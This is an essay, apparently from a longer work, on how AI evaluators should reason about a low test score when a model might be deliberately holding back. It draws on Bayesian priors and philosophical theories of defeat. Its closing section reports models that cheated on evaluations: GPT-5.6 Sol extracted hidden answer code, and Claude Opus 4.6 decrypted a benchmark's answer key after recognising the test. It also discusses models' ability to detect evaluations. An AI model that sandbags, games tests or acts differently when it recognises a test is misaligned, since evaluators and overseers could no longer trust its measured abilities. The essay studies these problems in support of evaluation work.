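
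A team that never considered that the model might hold back divides all its confidence between U and T. If it keeps their ratio the same, its priors are 0.67 and 0.33, and its posterior for "unable" is about 0.98. The team therefore puts its chance of being wrong at about 1 in 40, but with the fuller set of priors the chance is about 1 in 6.

The poor result nearly rules out T but doesn't help distinguish U from H. The odds of U to H are six to one both before and after the test. H rises from 0.10 to 0.14, in line with White's inequality. Further failures of the same kind would help very little, because even ruling out T completely would raise the posterior for "unable" only to 0.60/0.70, or 0.86. To exceed that, the team needs evidence that is less likely if the model is holding back. Suppose that models retry after errors 80% of the time under U or T but only 20% of the time under H, whatever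 their score. Ana saw the retries, so her posterior for "unable" rises to about 0.94.

### When the omission matters

How much the team loses by overlooking H depends on how probable H was. The table shows different prior probabilities for H, with U always twice as probable as T.

| Prior for holding back | Posterior for "unable" | Posterior for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered | 0.98 | None |
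| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

If the prior for H is 0.01, omitting H makes the team overconfident by little more than one percentage point. At a prior of 0.40, the model is as likely to be hiding the ability as to lack it. Whether the omission is harmless also depends on how confident the team needs to be before it reports "cannot". If it needs to be 95% sure, it can safely ignore H only when the prior is below about 0.018, and if 90% is enough, the limit is about 0.054. The team can't work out from its own numbers whether the prior is below the limit, because they don't include a prior for H.

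Evaluators already use Bayesian statistics, but mostly for other kinds of uncertainty. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty from the randomness in how models generate text. *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models the layered structure of complex evaluations. Using methods like these, the team could estimate that the model's success rate on such tasks is probably between 1% and 8%. But a model that was holding back could have produced the same 100 results, and the team would then have calculated the same interval.

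### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Carla had no probability for H at all, so she had nothing to average over. That is different from giving H a probability of zero, which is a strong opinion that no evidence can change, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The standard Bayesian rule for learning doesn't help her either, because it tells people how to revise their credences when they learn that something they had already considered is true. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, says that orthodox Bayesianism has no answer for someone who meets a completely new possibility.

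One proposal is to reserve some probability in advance for whatever one has overlooked. The philosopher Abner Shimony called such a hypothesis a catch-all. Carla's could be "the model is able, but for some reason I haven't thought of, it does not show it". If she gives this 0.05 and keeps U and T in the same proportion, her posterior for "unable" depends on how likely a poor result is under the catch-all. She doesn't know that probability, but it must be between 0 and 1, so her posterior must be between 0.91 and 0.98. A small catch-all thus limits how much an overlooked reason can change her conclusion, even though she can't say what the reason is.

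The obvious difficulty is justifying the 0.05. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, traces this complaint through several decades of philosophy of science. Wesley Salmon wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability", and Richard Bradley asked on what basis anyone could choose its probability when we know nothing about the possibilities it contains. De Canson replies that people often do know something useful about them. In her example, someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two genres, novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is something else, even though he can't say what. A physicist who knows how many successful theories later turned out to be false has a similar reason to expect that nobody has formulated the right theory yet. Evaluators could use their own history in the same way. If later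 reviewers had found an overlooked cause of failure in three of a team's last 20 evaluations, 0.15 would be a reasonable starting probability.

De Canson also argues that orthodox Bayesians must assign credences to catch-alls. Anyone with a credence in a proposition must also have one in its negation, so a team with credences in U and T must have one in "neither U nor T". On this account, Carla's team made a definite mistake before anyone mentioned holding back, because its credences in U and T added up to 1 and left none for "neither U nor T".

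Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, are unconvinced by catch-alls. They argue that to understand "everything else", a person would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, and by assumption she can't describe some of them. They allow that people can have credences in vague propositions, including ones that look like catch-alls, but they doubt that rationality requires it. Evaluators don't need to settle this, because a team that knows it has missed things before has an ordinary reason to expect to miss more. The main weakness of a catch-all is that it gives the team a reason to be less confident without helping it decide what to check.

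### When the possibility comes up

Suppose a colleague now asks Carla's team whether the model might have been holding back. Economists and philosophers call this awareness growth. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that a person who becomes aware of new possibilities should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. If P is her credence before and P⁺ her credence after, then for any two incompatible old possibilities A and B:

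P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

After the poor result, the team thought U 40 times as probable as T. Reverse Bayesianism requires it to keep that ratio but does not determine the probability of H. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule leaves the new probabilities partly undetermined, and they propose an additional assumption to narrow them down. If the team gives H a probability of 0.14, it gets 0.84 for U and 0.02 for T, as in the first table. If it gave H only 0.10, because about a tenth of such models hold back, it would be 88% confident in "unable". That is too high, because 0.10 was a reasonable figure before the test, and the poor result has since made holding back more likely.

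Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways awareness can grow. Someone wondering what film is on tonight may have thought only of thrillers and comedies. If she realises it could be a drama, the set of possibilities she considers has expanded. If she realises the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, she has refined that set, because each old possibility splits in two.

They argue that Reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement in either case. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. You now think an affair is less likely, relative to their being warm friends, than you did before, and this change is not irrational.

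The evaluators' problem has the same structure if the team began with the broader hypotheses "unable", at 0.60, and "able", at 0.40, and assumed that able models do badly only 5% of the time. After the poor result, the team would be 97% confident in "unable". The colleague's question then refines "able" into able models that try and able models that hold back. Steele and Stefánsson formulate a principle that they think underlies Reverse Bayesianism, and in cases of refinement it leaves all the old probabilities unchanged. The team would therefore stay at 97% after discovering a rival explanation for the only evidence it has. This cannot be right, because the team has learned that its 5% figure was wrong and should recalculate.

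So the right response depends partly on what the evaluator had in mind before her awareness grew. Roussos proposes first working out how the set of possibilities has changed, and only then extending credences to the new ones. Mahtani, in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that we also need to consider the attitudes people are disposed to have toward propositions they are unaware of. If Carla would have said "about one in ten" as soon as anyone asked about holding back, perhaps that was in some sense already her credence. This is a new form of the earlier problem of tacit belief, because it is just as unclear when a disposition to give a number counts as having a credence.

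Evaluators can also predict that their awareness will grow. Stefánsson, describing further work with Steele, says that rationality puts surprisingly strict limits on how people can expect to respond to such growth. It would be odd for a team to report 98% confidence while expecting to think of something next week that will lower it to 84%.

Martin Davies, who wrote *On Epistemic Entitlement* with Wright, suggests that we depart from the requirement that a person give every proposition some probability, high or low (quoted in McBride 2017, *Interim Review*). This would leave room for the liberal view of Moore's argument. McBride adds that a person may not yet have the concepts needed to consider a proposition such as "there is an external world".

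This is a good description of Carla before her colleague speaks, but it is less helpful afterwards. Once she has considered that the model might be holding back, she must be at least as confident that it isn't as she is in "cannot". She could become very confident about something she has never investigated, or become less confident in "cannot". Either would be consistent, but only the second seems reasonable without further evidence. McBride says that the proposal needs much more work.

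### Are priors any better than beliefs?

Probabilities resolve some of the disagreement about the five evaluators. Ben's hunch is no longer puzzling, because if it made him almost certain that the model was trying, he gets roughly the same 0.98 as Carla. He deserves no more trust than she does unless he has a reason for his certainty. Edith's doubt can be large or small, whereas earlier views treated it as either defeating her conclusion or not. If she gives holding back a probability of 0.01, she can be 96% confident in "cannot" and say so. If she gives it 0.40, she should not draw the conclusion. Dev gets the same numbers as Carla because the formula doesn't depend on whether his model was in fact trying.

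But one evaluator could give H a prior of 0.01 and another 0.20, and both would be consistent with Bayes's theorem. The same score would leave the first 96% confident and the second 71% confident. The dispute between conservatives and liberals then becomes a dispute about priors. A conservative will say that 0.01 is reasonable only if the evaluator has evidence that such models rarely hold back, while a liberal will say that it is reasonable until somebody gives her a reason to raise it.

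Roger White prefers a position between these. According to McBride, White thinks we are justified by default in assuming that our senses are generally reliable, without needing prior evidence or even an explicit belief that they are. This is attractive for perception, but a low default prior for H has the same problem as Williams's defaults, because any good reason for it would probably count as support.

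A high prior also differs from support, a gap that Silins pointed out in White's argument. Carla can have the high prior for not-H that her 98% requires without any evidence about effort. The formula does not answer Pryor's question, which McBride cites, of how confirming something probabilistically relates to giving someone a warrant for it.

An evaluator who can't defend a single number can at least give a range. De Canson suggests that imprecise credences, which replace one probability function with a set of them, may suit catch-alls. If the team thinks any probability from 0.01 to 0.20 is defensible for H, it can report that its confidence in "cannot" is between 71% and 96%. Readers would then know how much of the conclusion depends on an assumption the test did not examine.

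### Behaviour and internals

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses this framework to compare language models with people. In *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, conclusions about ability depend on priors over the strategies a system might be using, on likelihoods shaped by the demands of the task, and on averaging over auxiliary factors, which affect performance independently of the ability. For the 100 tasks, an able model tries with probability 0.75 and holds back with probability 0.25, so the likelihood of a poor result from an able model is:

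P(E | able) = 0.05 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.29

Carla's team in effect used 0.05. The team thought an unable model was 20 times as likely as an able one to produce a poor result, when it was only about three and a half times as likely.

According to this argument, psychologists, neuroscientists and evolutionary biologists have narrowed down the strategies that people plausibly use, and the main auxiliary factors, such as attention, motivation and working memory, are fairly well understood. Researchers know much less about either in language models. *Representation in large language models* recounts that the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether they shared words. Someone who looked only at its correct answers could easily have missed this. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related point that very different systems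 can produce the same outputs, and it treats output as only one part of the evidence for an ability.

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* concludes that behaviour is less decisive evidence about language models than about people, and that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can distinguish between hypotheses where behaviour cannot. The first conclusion is persuasive. If a job applicant badly wants the job, an examiner might put the probability that he is hiding his ability at 0.01, and few people would disagree. For an unfamiliar model, sensible evaluators could give probabilities that differ by a factor of 20 or more.

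The second half also requires that researchers know how to interpret what they find inside the model. This evidence enters the formula in the same way as Ana's retries, so it helps only if someone knows how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are optimistic about such evidence, but even they think it undermines the picture of models as mere imitators only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

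Friedman and Duede (2026) are more sceptical in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Much of their argument concerns probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect some property, such as whether the model represents a sentence as true. One well-known probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, so it had not learned to detect truth in general. Friedman and Duede also doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, since both affect what a model does across many subjects. We tell them apart in a person by changing what is at stake and watching whether she still acts as though the proposition were true.

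Friedman and Duede draw a parallel from neuroscience. Some electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another. Researchers had studied this by applying signals to the whole fish, until observations of hunting showed that such signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produce narrower ones. When the researchers used narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that interpretability should be grounded in studies of how models behave across varied conversations, tools and instructions. They don't reject work on internals, but they doubt that it provides even most of the answer.

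They recommend severe tests, a term from the philosopher Deborah Mayo for tests that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The 100 tasks are not a severe test of "cannot", because if the model were able, it would still have a 29% chance of producing the poor result that seems to confirm it. The test would be more severe if the instructions or rewards were changed so that a model that was holding back would probably stop.

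The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Friedman and Duede mostly criticise attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside models, whereas *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* is about which representations and computations produce an answer. Whether a model worked out a correct answer and then gave a wrong one is closer to the second kind of question. Internal evidence could be very useful there, especially with a model that detects when it is being tested and holds back under every set of instructions researchers try. Friedman and Duede admit that their own approach must account for this kind of strategic behaviour. But to know how often a probe for holding back is right, researchers must first try it on models they already know to be holding back, and they will usually know this from how those models were trained or how they behaved.

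## When an assumption nobody held defeats the conclusion

Carla never considered whether the model was trying, but that is no evidence that it wasn't. If the low score gave her some justification for concluding "cannot", something else would have to take that justification away. Philosophers call this loss defeat and its cause a defeater. Conservatives think Carla had no justification to lose, but defeat matters to them too, because Ana could lose hers even though she saw the model retry. Suppose, then, that the team's conclusion was justified at first.

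### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

John Pollock, who did the pioneering work on defeat, distinguished two kinds of defeater. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, simplify his definitions:

- A rebutting defeater for someone's belief is a reason for her to think the belief false.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason for her to think that her reasons for the belief are inadequate.

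In one of their examples, Carol sees what looks like an apple, picks it up, and finds that it feels like polished stone. This gives her a reason to believe that it isn't an apple, which is a rebutting defeater. If she sees an object that looks red and then learns that a red light is shining on it, she has an undercutting defeater for her belief that it is red. The object may still be red, but it would look red under that light even if it weren't.

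If a customer reported that the model had completed ten jobs of exactly this kind, the report would rebut the team's conclusion that the model cannot do the work. The possibility that the model recognised the test could at most undercut that conclusion. A model that lacks the ability can also recognise a test, so recognition is no reason to think that this one can do the work. But a model that recognises a test may hold back, so its score may not show what it can do. It might also try harder, and a low score would then be better evidence of inability than if it had not recognised the test. Recognition therefore undercuts the conclusion only if there is a real chance that it reduces effort.

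Baker-Hytch and Benton, in *Defeatism Defeated*, set out a common way of putting undercutting in terms of probability. If q is the evidence for p, and d is the undercutting defeater, then:

Pr(p | q & d) ≈ Pr(p)

Once a person has learned d, q makes almost no difference to how probable p is. In the Bayesian example, the team gave "unable" a probability of 0.60 before the test. If able models never hold back, the poor result raises this to 0.97. If half of them hold back, it rises only to 0.74, and if all of them do, it stays at 0.60. An undercutting defeater can therefore remove only part of the support for a conclusion. The customer's report could lower the probability far below 0.60.

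### A false assumption that nobody has evidence about

Dev's model gave up early, but nothing he had seen suggested this. If he learned it, he would lose his justification for concluding that the model cannot do the work. A truth that would remove someone's justification for a belief if they learned it is called a factual defeater.

Philosophers introduced factual defeaters to explain what knowledge requires beyond justified true belief. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, in *Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief* (1969), proposed that a person with a justified true belief lacks knowledge if a factual defeater undermines her justification. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time, because learning that the clock had stopped would remove her reason for believing it.

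However, Lehrer and Paxson saw that not every such truth can count. Suppose you see Tom Grabit, whom you know well, hide a library book under his coat. Unknown to you, his mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away that day and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. If you learned only that she had said this, you could no longer justifiably believe that Tom took the book. But she is a pathological liar, John does not exist, and Tom did take the book. Lehrer and Paxson think you knew all along that Tom took it, so the fact that she said otherwise is a misleading defeater.

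Lehrer and Paxson exclude Mrs Grabit's statement as a defeater by requiring that the person be justified in believing the defeating truth to be false. You had no reason to think that she hadn't said these things, so her statement doesn't affect your knowledge. This condition has a strange consequence for unheld assumptions. Dev had no evidence about effort, so he arguably wasn't justified in denying that the model gave up early, and this truth wouldn't defeat his knowledge. An evaluator who had seen misleading signs of effort would have been justified in denying it, and would lose her knowledge. Lehrer and Paxson could reply that Dev was justified in believing that the model failed because it lacked the ability, and that the falsehood of this explanation can defeat his knowledge.

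Peter Klein's solution, developed in the 1970s and in his book *Certainty* (1981), avoids this detour. He counts a defeater as misleading if it would remove the person's justification only by making some falsehood plausible. Mrs Grabit's statement is misleading because it would remove the justification only by suggesting, falsely, that Tom was away. "The model gave up early" would remove Dev's justification without making any falsehood plausible. It is therefore not misleading, and Dev doesn't know that the model can't do the work, even if it can't.

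Most philosophers who accept factual defeaters think they threaten knowledge but not justification. Graham and Lyons reject them even for knowledge, because they reject this way of analysing knowledge. An example in Fumerton's *You Can't Trust a Philosopher* shows why justification seems safe. As a joke, a colleague has told Diane that a department meeting is on Thursday at seven in the morning. Fumerton knows about the joke, and Diane would give up her belief if she did too. Until then, she has perfectly good reason for it. On Declan Smithies's account in *Why Justification Matters*, a justified belief is one that would survive ideal reflection on the information a person has, even if that information is incomplete or inaccurate. Dev could reflect perfectly on his 100 results and never discover that the model had given up.

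A philosopher who treats effort as an enabling condition can still say that Dev is unjustified, as in the case of the two teams with identical transcripts. But she should say that he never had any justification, not that he had some and lost it.

### Evidence the evaluator has but has not connected with the test

Suppose that in January one member of the team read a log from another project in which the same model wrote that its task looked like a test and then stopped after one attempt. She could remember this if asked, but it doesn't occur to her in March, when she concludes from the low score that the model cannot do the work.

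The case of the two jurors showed that evidence a person hasn't used cannot justify her belief. But as Graham and Lyons interpret Pollock, unused evidence can take justification away. If the January log had shown the model working hard, it would not have helped justify the team member's conclusion unless she had used it. The log actually shows that the model wasn't working hard, so it can count against her conclusion even though she never thought of it.

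Jennifer Lackey explains this with normative defeaters. On her definition, a normative defeater is a proposition that a person's evidence supports, that she ought to believe, and that would count against another of her beliefs if she believed it. In her example, Alice's otherwise reliable optometrist mistakenly tells her that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. Alice dismisses the diagnosis for no good reason, then sees a car accident and believes that it happened. Lackey thinks Alice ought to believe the diagnosis, and that the diagnosis therefore defeats her belief about the accident.

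Graham and Lyons agree that Alice's belief is unjustified but think the diagnosis itself is enough to explain why. They also describe a case that Lackey's definition handles badly. Edwina phones David from outside to say that it is raining, and then Fiona phones to say that it isn't. David has no reason to trust one more than the other. Fiona's call defeats his belief that it is raining, but he should then suspend judgement rather than believe that it is dry. Similarly, the January log gives the team member less reason to believe that the model didn't hold back in March, but it doesn't oblige her to believe that it did.

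How much the log matters depends partly on how easily she could recall it. Graham and Lyons imagine Chuck, who believes that he has never owned a weapon, although his parents gave him some throwing stars for a birthday in the 1980s. His justification is much weaker than it seemed if he would remember them after three seconds' thought, but only slightly weaker if remembering would take long concentration and watching some ninja films.

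The harder part for the team member is seeing why the log is relevant. If the question "Was it trying?" would immediately remind her of the log, then the log already weakens her conclusion, even if nobody asks. People therefore gain less than it seemed by overlooking awkward questions. But if she would need a long explanation of how models behave in tests to see the connection, the log weakens her conclusion very little.

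Graham and Lyons are reliabilists, and they use this idea to repair Goldman's condition that no other reliable process available to a person would have led her to drop her belief. Bob Beddor had objected with a case in which a reliable source warns someone who irrationally distrusts it and would never take the warning seriously. No process available to her would change her mind, yet the warning surely defeats her belief. Graham and Lyons therefore ask what the process would give her good reason to believe, rather than what she would believe. An evaluator's conclusion is thus no safer because she would have dismissed the January log. The process may use only what is already in her mind, so an unopened encyclopedia doesn't defeat every belief it contradicts.

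Richard Feldman has proposed a much stricter limit, under which a person's evidence at a given moment includes only her conscious mental states. The log would then have no effect in March. But people can keep only a few things in mind at once, perhaps about four, so an evaluator would have hardly any evidence for anything.

Edith raises the opposite problem, because she has a doubt and may have no evidence for it. Lackey holds that even an unjustified doubt can defeat a belief, since it is irrational to hold the two together. Graham and Lyons reply that a person can remove the conflict by giving up either attitude. *A defense of doxastic defeaters* (2025) supports Lackey's view that such defeaters exist. Still, Graham and Lyons seem right that Edith should give up the doubt if she has no evidence for it and strong evidence for her belief.

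### Evidence the evaluator should have had

The evidence may also be in a paper that nobody on the team has read. Here, "normative defeater" has a different sense from Lackey's. Graham and Lyons illustrate this sense with a letter hidden under a doormat. The resident doesn't know the letter is there, but for some reason she should have looked, and reading it would give her a defeater for one of her beliefs.

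Sanford Goldberg is the main defender of this idea. In *Should have known* (2017), he argues that a person should have known something if she doesn't know it, other people legitimately expect her to be informed, and she could meet that expectation only by knowing it. He thinks this can be true even if she couldn't have known it from the evidence she had. A client who pays for an evaluation might legitimately expect the evaluators to follow research on how models behave in tests.

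In a related example from Harman's book *Thought*, Jill reads in a newspaper that a political leader has been assassinated. The report is true, but the leader's associates have since denied it on television to prevent a coup. Nearly everyone else has heard the denials, and Harman thinks Jill doesn't know the leader is dead, because of this evidence she doesn't have. Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, points out that Harman would have said her belief was still justified. Goldberg thinks this position is unstable, because either the denials don't affect Jill's knowledge or they destroy it by defeating her justification. He concedes that the second option requires accepting normative defeat, a minority view.

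Goldberg's *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016) sets two limits on justification, in a principle that Benton quotes in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*. A person's belief can be no more justified than her actual evidence makes it, and no more justified than it would have been if she had acquired the evidence she should have had and responded to it rationally. On Goldberg's view, the lower of the two limits applies even if she had good but misleading reason to think that the missing evidence would support her.

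Baker-Hytch and Benton ask how anyone can tell which propositions a person should believe. If you are sitting in front of a heat fan and someone tells you that you are cold, you can reject what he says and still know you are warm. Benton adds that someone who miscounts an audience can still know he has enough handouts, although others could reasonably expect him to have known the right number.

Baker-Hytch and Benton explain apparent defeat with a rule that people should believe only what they know. They compare it to the rule that drivers must stop at red lights. A driver who passes a red light hidden by a tree breaks the rule but isn't to blame. A driver trying to follow the rule must also stop if she thinks the light is red, and it would be irrational to drive on even if the light was green. In the same way, someone who comes to think that she doesn't know something should stop believing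 it, even though she may be wrong about not knowing it. An evaluator who reads a worrying paper, decides that she doesn't know what the model can do, and still believes that it can't do the task can therefore be criticized, but this doesn't show that the paper destroyed her knowledge.

This explains much of what seems wrong in such cases without a separate theory of defeat. Awkwardly, though, an evaluator who reads the paper and dismisses it doesn't break the second rule, because she never comes to think that she lacks knowledge. Baker-Hytch and Benton can say that she may have a bad habit, but on their account whether the habit is bad depends on how often it leads her to believe things she doesn't know. Pollock's view gives a better answer, because the paper is now part of her evidence even though she dismissed it.

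### What an evaluator ought to check

Goldberg bases the "should" on expectations that belong to a social practice. Benton objects that many reasonable expectations create no obligation. If a professor always returns her referee reports within a week, editors will reasonably expect the next one within a week, but she breaks no rule by taking two. Similarly, a team's habit of reading new papers quickly doesn't oblige it to continue. The team's professional role is a better basis for an obligation, because evaluators judge tests for people who cannot easily examine the tests themselves. Even then, the profession has to settle which papers a competent evaluator reads and how soon, and a young profession may not have done so.

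The stakes also seem relevant. A team should look harder for mistakes when its conclusion that a model cannot do a task will decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale than when it is writing a blog post. But the danger isn't evidence about whether the model was trying. *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines a way to accept both points. Pragmatic encroachment is the view that whether a person knows something can depend on what is at stake for her. An opponent of this view can say that she still knows it, but the stakes defeat it as a reason for acting. A team could then be justified in believing that the model cannot do the task and still have insufficient reason to recommend its release.

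The effort a check takes also matters. We can easily excuse a team for not reading everything about language models, but not for skipping a ten-minute search. Still, a check that someone ought to make won't always find anything. Benton points out that we can rightly tell a speaker she should have had better evidence for what she asserted, even if no such evidence existed.

These are reasons to criticise how people inquire, but they don't by themselves show that the conclusions lose support. Suppose a lazy evaluator never searches the literature, and it happens to contain nothing relevant. She is to blame, but no missing evidence counts against her conclusion. A careful evaluator may search and still miss an important paper because it was misfiled in a database. She has done all that her clients could expect, so even Goldberg needn't say that she should have had that evidence. *Evidentialism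 & Normative Expectations* quotes Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's statement of the opposing view: "Justified beliefs can result from epistemically irresponsible actions."

Goldberg connects the two by pointing out that relying on a person who lacks evidence she should have had carries a greater risk of error. This is a good reason for clients to trust careless evaluators less, but a weaker reason to think that the same evidence supports a careless evaluator's conclusion less than it supports a careful evaluator's.

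### One conclusion at four dates

The theories disagree most clearly about cases that unfold over time. On 1 March, a team concludes from a low score that a model cannot do the work. On 1 April, a paper reports that similar models recognise tests like this one and sometimes hold back. The team should have read the paper by May but doesn't read it until 1 June, while working on something else. On 8 June, someone realises that the paper bears on the March test.

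Suppose the model was in fact trying but lacks the ability, and the team's justification was good enough for knowledge in March. In the table, "unknown truths" refers to Klein's view of knowledge. "Evidence possessed" refers to Pollock's view of justification, together with Graham and Lyons's point about how easily a person could use her evidence. "Evidence owed" refers to Goldberg's view of justification, and "knowledge rule" refers to Baker-Hytch and Benton's alternative.

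| Date | Unknown truths | Evidence possessed | Evidence owed | Knowledge rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: test | Knows | Justified | Justified | Knows |
| 1 April: paper appears | Knows, because the paper is misleading about this model | Justified | Justified at first, less so by May | Knows |
| 1 June: team reads it | Knows only if still justified | Less justified, if the connection is easy to see | Already less justified | Can still know |
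| 8 June: team sees the connection | Loses knowledge if it loses justification | Defeated, unless it has an answer | No further loss from the paper | Can still know, but must drop the belief if it thinks it doesn't |

If the model had given up early in March, then on Klein's view the team would not have known at any date that the model lacks the ability, even if that conclusion was right. The verdicts on justification would be the same, because the team would have the same evidence.

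Benton finds the third and fourth rows of Goldberg's column strange. On Goldberg's principle, the team's justification has already fallen before it reads the bad news, whereas one would expect it to fall when the team reads it. Goldberg could say that justification falls partly when the team should have read the paper and partly when it does, though Benton thinks he would then need to say how much it falls each time. Goldberg might do better to distinguish justification from confidence, and say that only in June does the team's confidence drop to the level its justification reached in May.

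That reply makes the principle consistent, but it is hard to see how the team could have followed the principle in May, when it didn't know what the paper reported and so couldn't have lowered its confidence by the right amount. The useful advice would have been to look for new research, and a duty to inquire covers that without implying that the team's conclusion was any less justified before June. The dispute still matters to a later reviewer of the evaluation, who has to decide whether the team drew a bad conclusion in May or merely failed to keep up with its reading.

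### Checking afterwards

Reading the paper does not necessarily settle the matter, because other reasons can defeat a defeater. Matheson (2015) makes this point about disagreement in *Epistemic Norms and Self-Defeat*. Learning that an equally competent person disagrees counts against someone's justification for a belief, but other reasons may cancel this effect and leave her as justified as before.

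Suppose the team finds that every model in the paper had received a message announcing an assessment, while the team's own tasks looked like ordinary work. The team now has a reason to think the paper's warning doesn't apply to its test. Somebody might then discover that one of the team's files was called "eval_final", which would weaken that reason. On the Pollockian view, as Graham and Lyons describe it, the conclusion loses its justification if the number of levels in such a chain is odd and keeps it if the number is even. They suspect that the higher levels usually matter less, because people find them harder to think of and to appreciate.

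Instead of answering the paper, the team could run a new test. Fumerton compares meeting someone who disagrees about a sum with adding up a column of figures again and getting a different total. At that point a person has no more reason to trust her second attempt than her first, and can only keep adding. But if the model completes 60 of 100 similar tasks in the new test, and nothing suggests leaked answers or a faulty grader, those successes show that it can do such tasks, despite its low score on the first test. If it completes four, the new score matches the old one, but this helps only if the team has removed whatever might have led the model to recognise the first test. Otherwise the same problem could have affected both scores.

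Checking can restore the old justification or create a new one, depending on what the conclusion now rests on. Smithies distinguishes a belief that would survive reflection on its actual basis from one that would survive only if its basis changed. If the team shows that the paper doesn't apply, the March score justifies "cannot" again. On Pollock's view, the score supported that conclusion all along, and the paper only kept the support from being enough. If the team instead relies on a new test because it no longer trusts the first, it has a new justification for the same conclusion.

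Carla's case is less clear, even if she only answers the paper. In March she relied on the score and had no view about effort. By the end of June she believes the model was trying and has evidence for it, which she would probably cite if challenged. A liberal can say she has regained her original justification and added to it. A conservative will say she is justified for the first time, because she now has the support Ana had from the beginning.

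Good results in June can't make a report that was unjustified in May justified, because justification at a given time, as Fumerton treats it, depends on the evidence a person has at that time. Goldberg's principle allows an exception. If the team should have read the paper in April, perhaps it should also have compared the paper's tests with its own, and it might then have ended up as confident as before. In that case, the evidence it should have had includes the answer to the paper as well as the paper itself, so the team lost no justification, even in the weeks when it knew about neither.

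## Evidence on whether evaluators' assumptions about models hold

Since 2025, researchers have published many real papers like the fictional one that appeared on 1 April, checking several assumptions that evaluators often leave unstated. Some of the checks overturned a conclusion, and others only weakened it. In a few cases the conclusion survived because it had other support or because it didn't need the test to show as much.

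### Solving the task as intended

When a model passes a test, evaluators usually assume that it solved the tasks as intended. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that a lot can depend on this assumption when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then calculated the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time.

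METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, and the results differed widely. The last column of the table shows what a reader must assume to treat each figure as a measure of ability.

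| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have solved those tasks honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks are representative |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Cheating on a task shows the ability to do it |

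None of these assumptions clearly holds. A model may cheat on a task that it could have solved honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Finding an answer in hidden code is a different skill from writing the program, so 270 hours is probably too high. METR's tasks also can't reliably measure a horizon that long. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

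The choice also affects how the model compares with others. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An evaluator who never considered cheating would have counted every apparent success and reported that the model was far ahead of both.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. Cheating on the other benchmarks would do little to weaken this argument, because it would have raised the scores, and they still did not look exceptional. The argument assumes that the model did not deliberately underperform on those benchmarks and that OpenAI reported the scores accurately.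 OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.

A model can also bypass a task without exploiting a fault in the grader. *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions*, in The Hans India, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified a question as coming from the BrowseComp benchmark, then found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it.

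### Recognising a test

Claude Opus 4.6 could look for the answer key only because it had guessed that it was in a test. This kind of recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters even when there is no answer key to find, because evaluators who want to know how a model tends to behave usually assume that it would behave the same way outside the test. That assumption can hold even for a model that recognises every test, provided the model doesn't act on what it recognises. Researchers have much better evidence on whether models recognise tests than on whether this changes their behaviour.

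Models can tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

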